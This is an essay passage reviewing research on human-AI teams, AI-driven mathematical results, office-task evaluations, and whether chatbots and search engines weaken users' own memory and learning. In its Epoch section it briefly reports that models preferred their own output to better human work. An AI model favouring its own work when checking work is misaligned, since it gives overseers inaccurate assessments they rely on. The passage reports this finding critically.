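*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, tested a broader medical task than choosing one option from a list. The 101 generalist physicians in the study wrote management plans for cases that real doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and the scores penalized both harmful recommendations and important omissions. Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone.

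This was partly because the physicians hardly used GPT-5.4. Those who consulted it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to what they had already written, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model. This synergy was possible because the physicians and the model missed different things.

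This is encouraging for the synergy claim, but nobody produced those combined plans. The comparison is also with GPT-5.4 as the physicians used it, in short conversations. The scoring was strict about omissions, so an experienced doctor who didn't state something obvious lost points.

A small study of writing did find that people and AI together outperformed either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians at a single hospital revised AI drafts of explanations about end-of-life care, and 30 healthcare professionals rated the texts for medical validity. An estimated 85 percent of the scores for the revised drafts were 4 or above, compared with 65 percent for texts by physicians alone and 53 percent for the AI's. This fits the earlier finding about creative tasks. The AI also scored lower than the physicians on this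 measure, and teams have generally done best when the AI is the weaker partner.

Complementary errors are a reason to get a second opinion, but that opinion can come from another AI model instead of a person. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans, and teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

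### Research and office work in 2026

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can work without a human partner comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each with up to three terms. Since 1999, researchers had widely relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refuted the hypothesis, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) explains. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm with no human input. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), which cites the result, lists Claude as the author.

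The discovery is important for theory but has no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than anyone could ever write down. Researchers are now working out what should replace the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* proposes going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990.

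The division of labor was different in Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model proved that computers can solve both slightly faster than most experts had believed possible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof and strengthened the result. The team's theorem was therefore better than the model's, but this was not an experiment, and the model might have found the stronger version if someone had asked it to try again.

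A person can improve the result just by asking the AI to try again. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to keep going, and after a day and a half of coordinating about 60 copies of itself, it found a new lower bound on a related quantity. Sumner mostly gave encouragement. He corrected no mathematics, so *c* was zero, but Claude would not have made a second attempt without him.

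Office work looks different. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including newer ones, had still not met the staff standard on any task.

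The best model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, nevertheless scored 82 percent, compared with an average of 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose 17 points in about a month. The models' remaining weaknesses were largely in judgment. They reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault if they are used to check work.

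Epoch compared AI with people and did not test teams. But Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy on tasks that people do better than AI, so a centaur is probably still the best worker in that office for now. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI can try hundreds of ideas and discard the failures without a person's help. Nobody has a comparable test for a research plan, or for whether a research article makes the right point.

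### How long the centaur phase might last

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told The New York Times in February 2026 that software was in a "centaur phase" that might be brief. His company sells AI for programming, so he has an interest in the prediction. But the arithmetic of checking also supports it, as does chess, where the human advantage had almost vanished by 2017.

The case for a lasting human contribution is stronger if it rests on deciding which problems are worth solving and whether the answers are good enough, rather than on catching errors. A more accurate AI does not remove the need for someone to make those decisions. The results on dividing up tasks offer some support for this view. But the human contribution may become very small. If telling a model to keep going counts as teamwork, then almost every result is the work of a centaur, and the synergy claim is true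 but no longer interesting.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, asks instead who is in charge. In his terms, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a *reverse centaur* is a person who has to assist one. One of his examples is a hospital that fires most of its radiologists and keeps a few to approve an AI's readings at high speed. When the AI misses a tumor, the radiologist who approved the reading takes the blame.

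Doctorow's objection applies however good the AI is. A rushed radiologist will correct few errors, so the team will perform about as well as the machine alone, and the hospital may be satisfied with that. This arrangement looks like a centaur because one person and one machine are working on the same scans, and researchers who record only the team's score cannot distinguish the two.

### What Thompson says about generative AI

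Thompson was wary of chatbots at first. In a December 2022 blog essay, *On Bullshit, And AI-Generated Prose*, he looked at ChatGPT's writing by applying the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth.

His reporting on programmers is more favorable. For *Coding After Coders: The End of Computer Programming as We Know It*, published in The New York Times Magazine in March 2026, he spoke to more than 70 software developers, including some at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. One of them, Simon Willison, praised the article as accurate. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Thompson acknowledges that it might seem "reckless" to let AI agents release code when they are prone to making things up. But the developers told him that programming has a "unique quality" in that they can keep the AI grounded in reality by making it test whether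 the code works.

Tests are a good way to check code because a well-written test exposes errors and leaves working code alone, so it has a high *c* and almost no *w*. Cramton and Stephen judged for themselves which of their engines' moves to reject, whereas a programmer who relies on tests hands much of that judgment to software and contributes mainly by deciding what the program should do and what would count as working.

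Another of Thompson's interviewees, the technology writer Anil Dash, is more concerned with what happens to the programmers. In *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026) writes that language models can now virtually become "entire software factories", and that this changes the power dynamics of making software as well as the economics. The reviewers who asked in 2013 who profits from digital tools raised much the same issue. A programmer's higher output does not settle it, because an employer can use the gain to give programmers more interesting work or to employ fewer of them.

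## Whether the tools improve their users' own minds

A programmer who finishes more work with an AI agent may have become a better programmer, a worse one, or neither. To find out, someone has to test the programmer without the agent. The claim that tools improve their users' minds is about P, what a person can do alone. A higher team score, T, is no evidence for that claim, because T can rise while P falls.

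A fair test also needs a comparison group. People usually improve at whatever they practice, so a student whose test scores rise over a term with a chatbot might have improved more without it.

### If the tool is always there

Thompson's side can answer any test of this kind with Andy Clark's theory, which the book borrows. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind does not stop at the skull. In their best-known example, two people are on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

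If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after a blow to the head. Likewise, a person who always carries a phone should be tested with it. P and T are then equal, and any tool that improves someone's results also improves their mind.

Some philosophers reject the argument. One objection is that words in a notebook mean something only because people read them that way, whereas a thought has meaning without a reader. Even those who accept the argument may doubt that it applies to search engines and chatbots. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can reach it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote the entries himself because he had accepted them as true. Clark and Chalmers thought the last condition was debatable. A phone's contact list comes close to meeting these conditions. A search engine often returns pages its user has never seen, and a chatbot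 composes new answers, which the user would be unwise to trust without checking.

The argument also helps Thompson less than it seems to. It turns the mind claim into the augmentation claim, which Carr never disputed, and it doesn't support Thompson's statement that the tools can leave people smarter even when they aren't using them. People sometimes have to think without the tools, as in an exam or a chess tournament, or when they need to notice that the machine is wrong.

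### What people remember when a computer saves it

Thompson's account of search engines relies on a 2011 *Science* paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. The paper reported four experiments, and the best-known failed replication tested only the first.

In that experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. Then, while holding a six-digit number in memory, they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to indicate the color. They were slower when the words were about computers, especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet, and that this thought distracted the students from the color.

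Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments, generally taking the first significant result in each paper. For Sparrow's experiment, they found no significant effect, even after enlarging their sample to 234 people. Sparrow's team had not answered their requests for materials, and Sparrow later objected that the new version differed from hers. She also thought the computer words, which dated from 2006 and included "Altavista" and "Netscape", were obsolete.

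In *No conclusive evidence*, Hesselmann (2020) tried again with her objections in mind. He showed each word only once, gave a new number before every word, and used current terms such as "smartphone". After hard questions, his 89 participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. By his calculation, the data were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

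The finding that matters more to Thompson, that people remember less of what a computer has saved, has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in two experiments, but only when a practice round had shown people that the saving worked. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, had people type lists of words into a document, which they could consult during the first two memory tests. Nobody could consult the document when tested on a third list, of 48 words, but only half the participants knew this in advance. Those who expected to have the list remembered fewer of the words and fewer of the categories the words belonged to.

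Less evidence supports the other half of transactive memory, the claim that people remember where to find what they have forgotten. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, tested 22 middle school pupils, who recalled 31 percent of a set of facts and 35 percent of the folders that held them. That difference is too small to mean anything with so few pupils. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate effect overall, but they combined outcomes as different as recall, brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence.

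The 2011 paper's title refers to Google, but The Psychologist pointed out that the study did not involve the internet, and that people might have done the same with a notebook or a friend. The experiments on saving also measure memory for particular items over a few minutes, not whether years of using a search engine make a person's memory better or worse in general, which is what Thompson and Carr disagree about.

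Saving one thing does seem to help people learn another, which supports Thompson's view. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports three experiments that confirmed and extended an earlier finding that people learned new material better if they had first saved the old. In one of the three, people also remembered the saved material less well. This looks like a trade-off, and whether it leaves someone better off depends on what they go on to learn.

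### After the chatbot is gone

A search engine finds a page, which the user still has to read. A chatbot can do the whole exercise, so it could replace much more of the user's thinking.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test on their own.

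KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those without AI, so its hints prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more.

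The researchers think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students with AI were too optimistic about their learning. The study covered only one school, and its four sessions cannot show what happens over years.

Studies from 2026 have larger samples and cover longer periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results at first, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Because the help was brief and the test came right afterward, the trials may have measured a temporary loss of patience more than a loss of skill.

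*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows a commercial learning platform for a much longer period, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares mathematics problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. *PAUSE* (2026), summarizing the findings from 3.2 million interactions over ten years, reports that time spent on the problems students could easily hand off fell sharply and that students did lastingly worse on later supervised questions. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or recorded who did. But a general decline in effort or schooling should have affected both kinds of problem, so comparing them gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

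Skilled adults may be vulnerable too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar code library. It also describes a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without AI afterward. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the patients or the workload may also have changed.

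Surveys are weaker evidence. In 2025 Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers about their use of generative AI, and those who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which discusses the survey, warns that such workers may get fewer chances to develop their judgment. That is plausible, but the survey relied on self-reports and did not test anyone without AI. Some workers may have thought less because the task needed less thought.

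### The essay study and its brain scans

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) drew the most public attention of these studies but is probably the least conclusive. It recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, a third with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with no tools. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

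The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when ChatGPT users later wrote without it. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also find that the study's text and discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, the only one that tested participants after ChatGPT was taken away. Participants had seen the essay prompts before, so practice could explain some of the changes. Lower brain connectivity might reflect a different strategy or less motivation rather than weaker thinking. Thompson made a similar point about brain scans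 when he answered Carr.

The quoting result can be explained without a theory of the brain, because people who let ChatGPT write their sentences would naturally find them harder to quote. The search engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tools, which mildly supports Thompson's case, since search was the technology he was defending in 2013.

### When AI helps people learn

In a more recent experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. The students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second.

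The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Because the experiment compared students with and without AI, this difference may partly reflect the kind of student who asks for explanations. Students with AI also enjoyed the work more, and they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. This shift probably helps explain why they knew more about the topic, but it doesn't suggest they became better writers.

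So P rose here on a test of knowledge over a week. The best evidence on effects that last years comes from chess, where Thompson started.

### Chess computers as training partners

Tournament players can't use computers during games, so their ratings measure P. Thompson cites the falling age of new grandmasters, but that could have causes other than computers. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) separates the effect of computers from other causes by comparing players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, which hardly any reached until 1989. The study covers 1970 to 2000 and uses about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

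Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about eleven Elo points. The two regions followed the same trend before 1977, the West pulled ahead while only its players had the machines, and the gap closed after 1989. The gain was small, making a player about three percent more likely to beat a former equal. But Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where the machines were available, not who used them, so players who trained with one probably gained more.

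Several details suggest that the computers caused the improvement. Early machines always opened the same way when they played White, so people got better practice by taking White, and Western players improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the machines of the time benefited, and the benefit was larger for those with few chess events nearby.

That last result supports Thompson's explanation, because it shows a machine replacing a human partner who was hard to find. But an average gain of eleven points cannot explain how someone becomes a grandmaster at age twelve. The study also measures the effect of playing against chess computers, whereas Thompson gives much of the credit to databases of past games.

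Players who had access to computers became worse at punishing a human opponent's blunders, presumably because they had seen fewer blunders in training. Computers don't get tired, so they don't make the mistakes people make when they lose concentration. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance* therefore recommends practice with both machines and people.

### Which uses build skill

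A chess computer used as an opponent leaves players to find their own moves, then shows them their mistakes. An engine that recommends moves during a game, as in freestyle chess, does part of that work for them. The same program can be used either way, and so can a chatbot. The students in Turkey who could get answers did worse on their own, while those who could get only hints did not. Contractor and Reyes found a lasting gain among students who had AI explain the topic, but not among those who had it write the essay.

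But making the user do the work does not guarantee a benefit. The hint-giving tutor left students no better at mathematics than ordinary practice did, perhaps because they already had a teacher and suitable exercises. The chess players who gained most were those with the fewest other chances to practice. A tool seems most likely to improve P when it gives people practice or explanations they would otherwise lack, and to lower it when it replaces practice they would otherwise have had.

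People may not choose the version of a tool that teaches them more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study whose participants preferred more automated AI help because it took less effort, although it was worse for their thinking. The overconfident students in Turkey also had little reason to change their habits. A school can give its students a tutor that withholds answers, but a student who wants the answer can usually get it from an ordinary chatbot.
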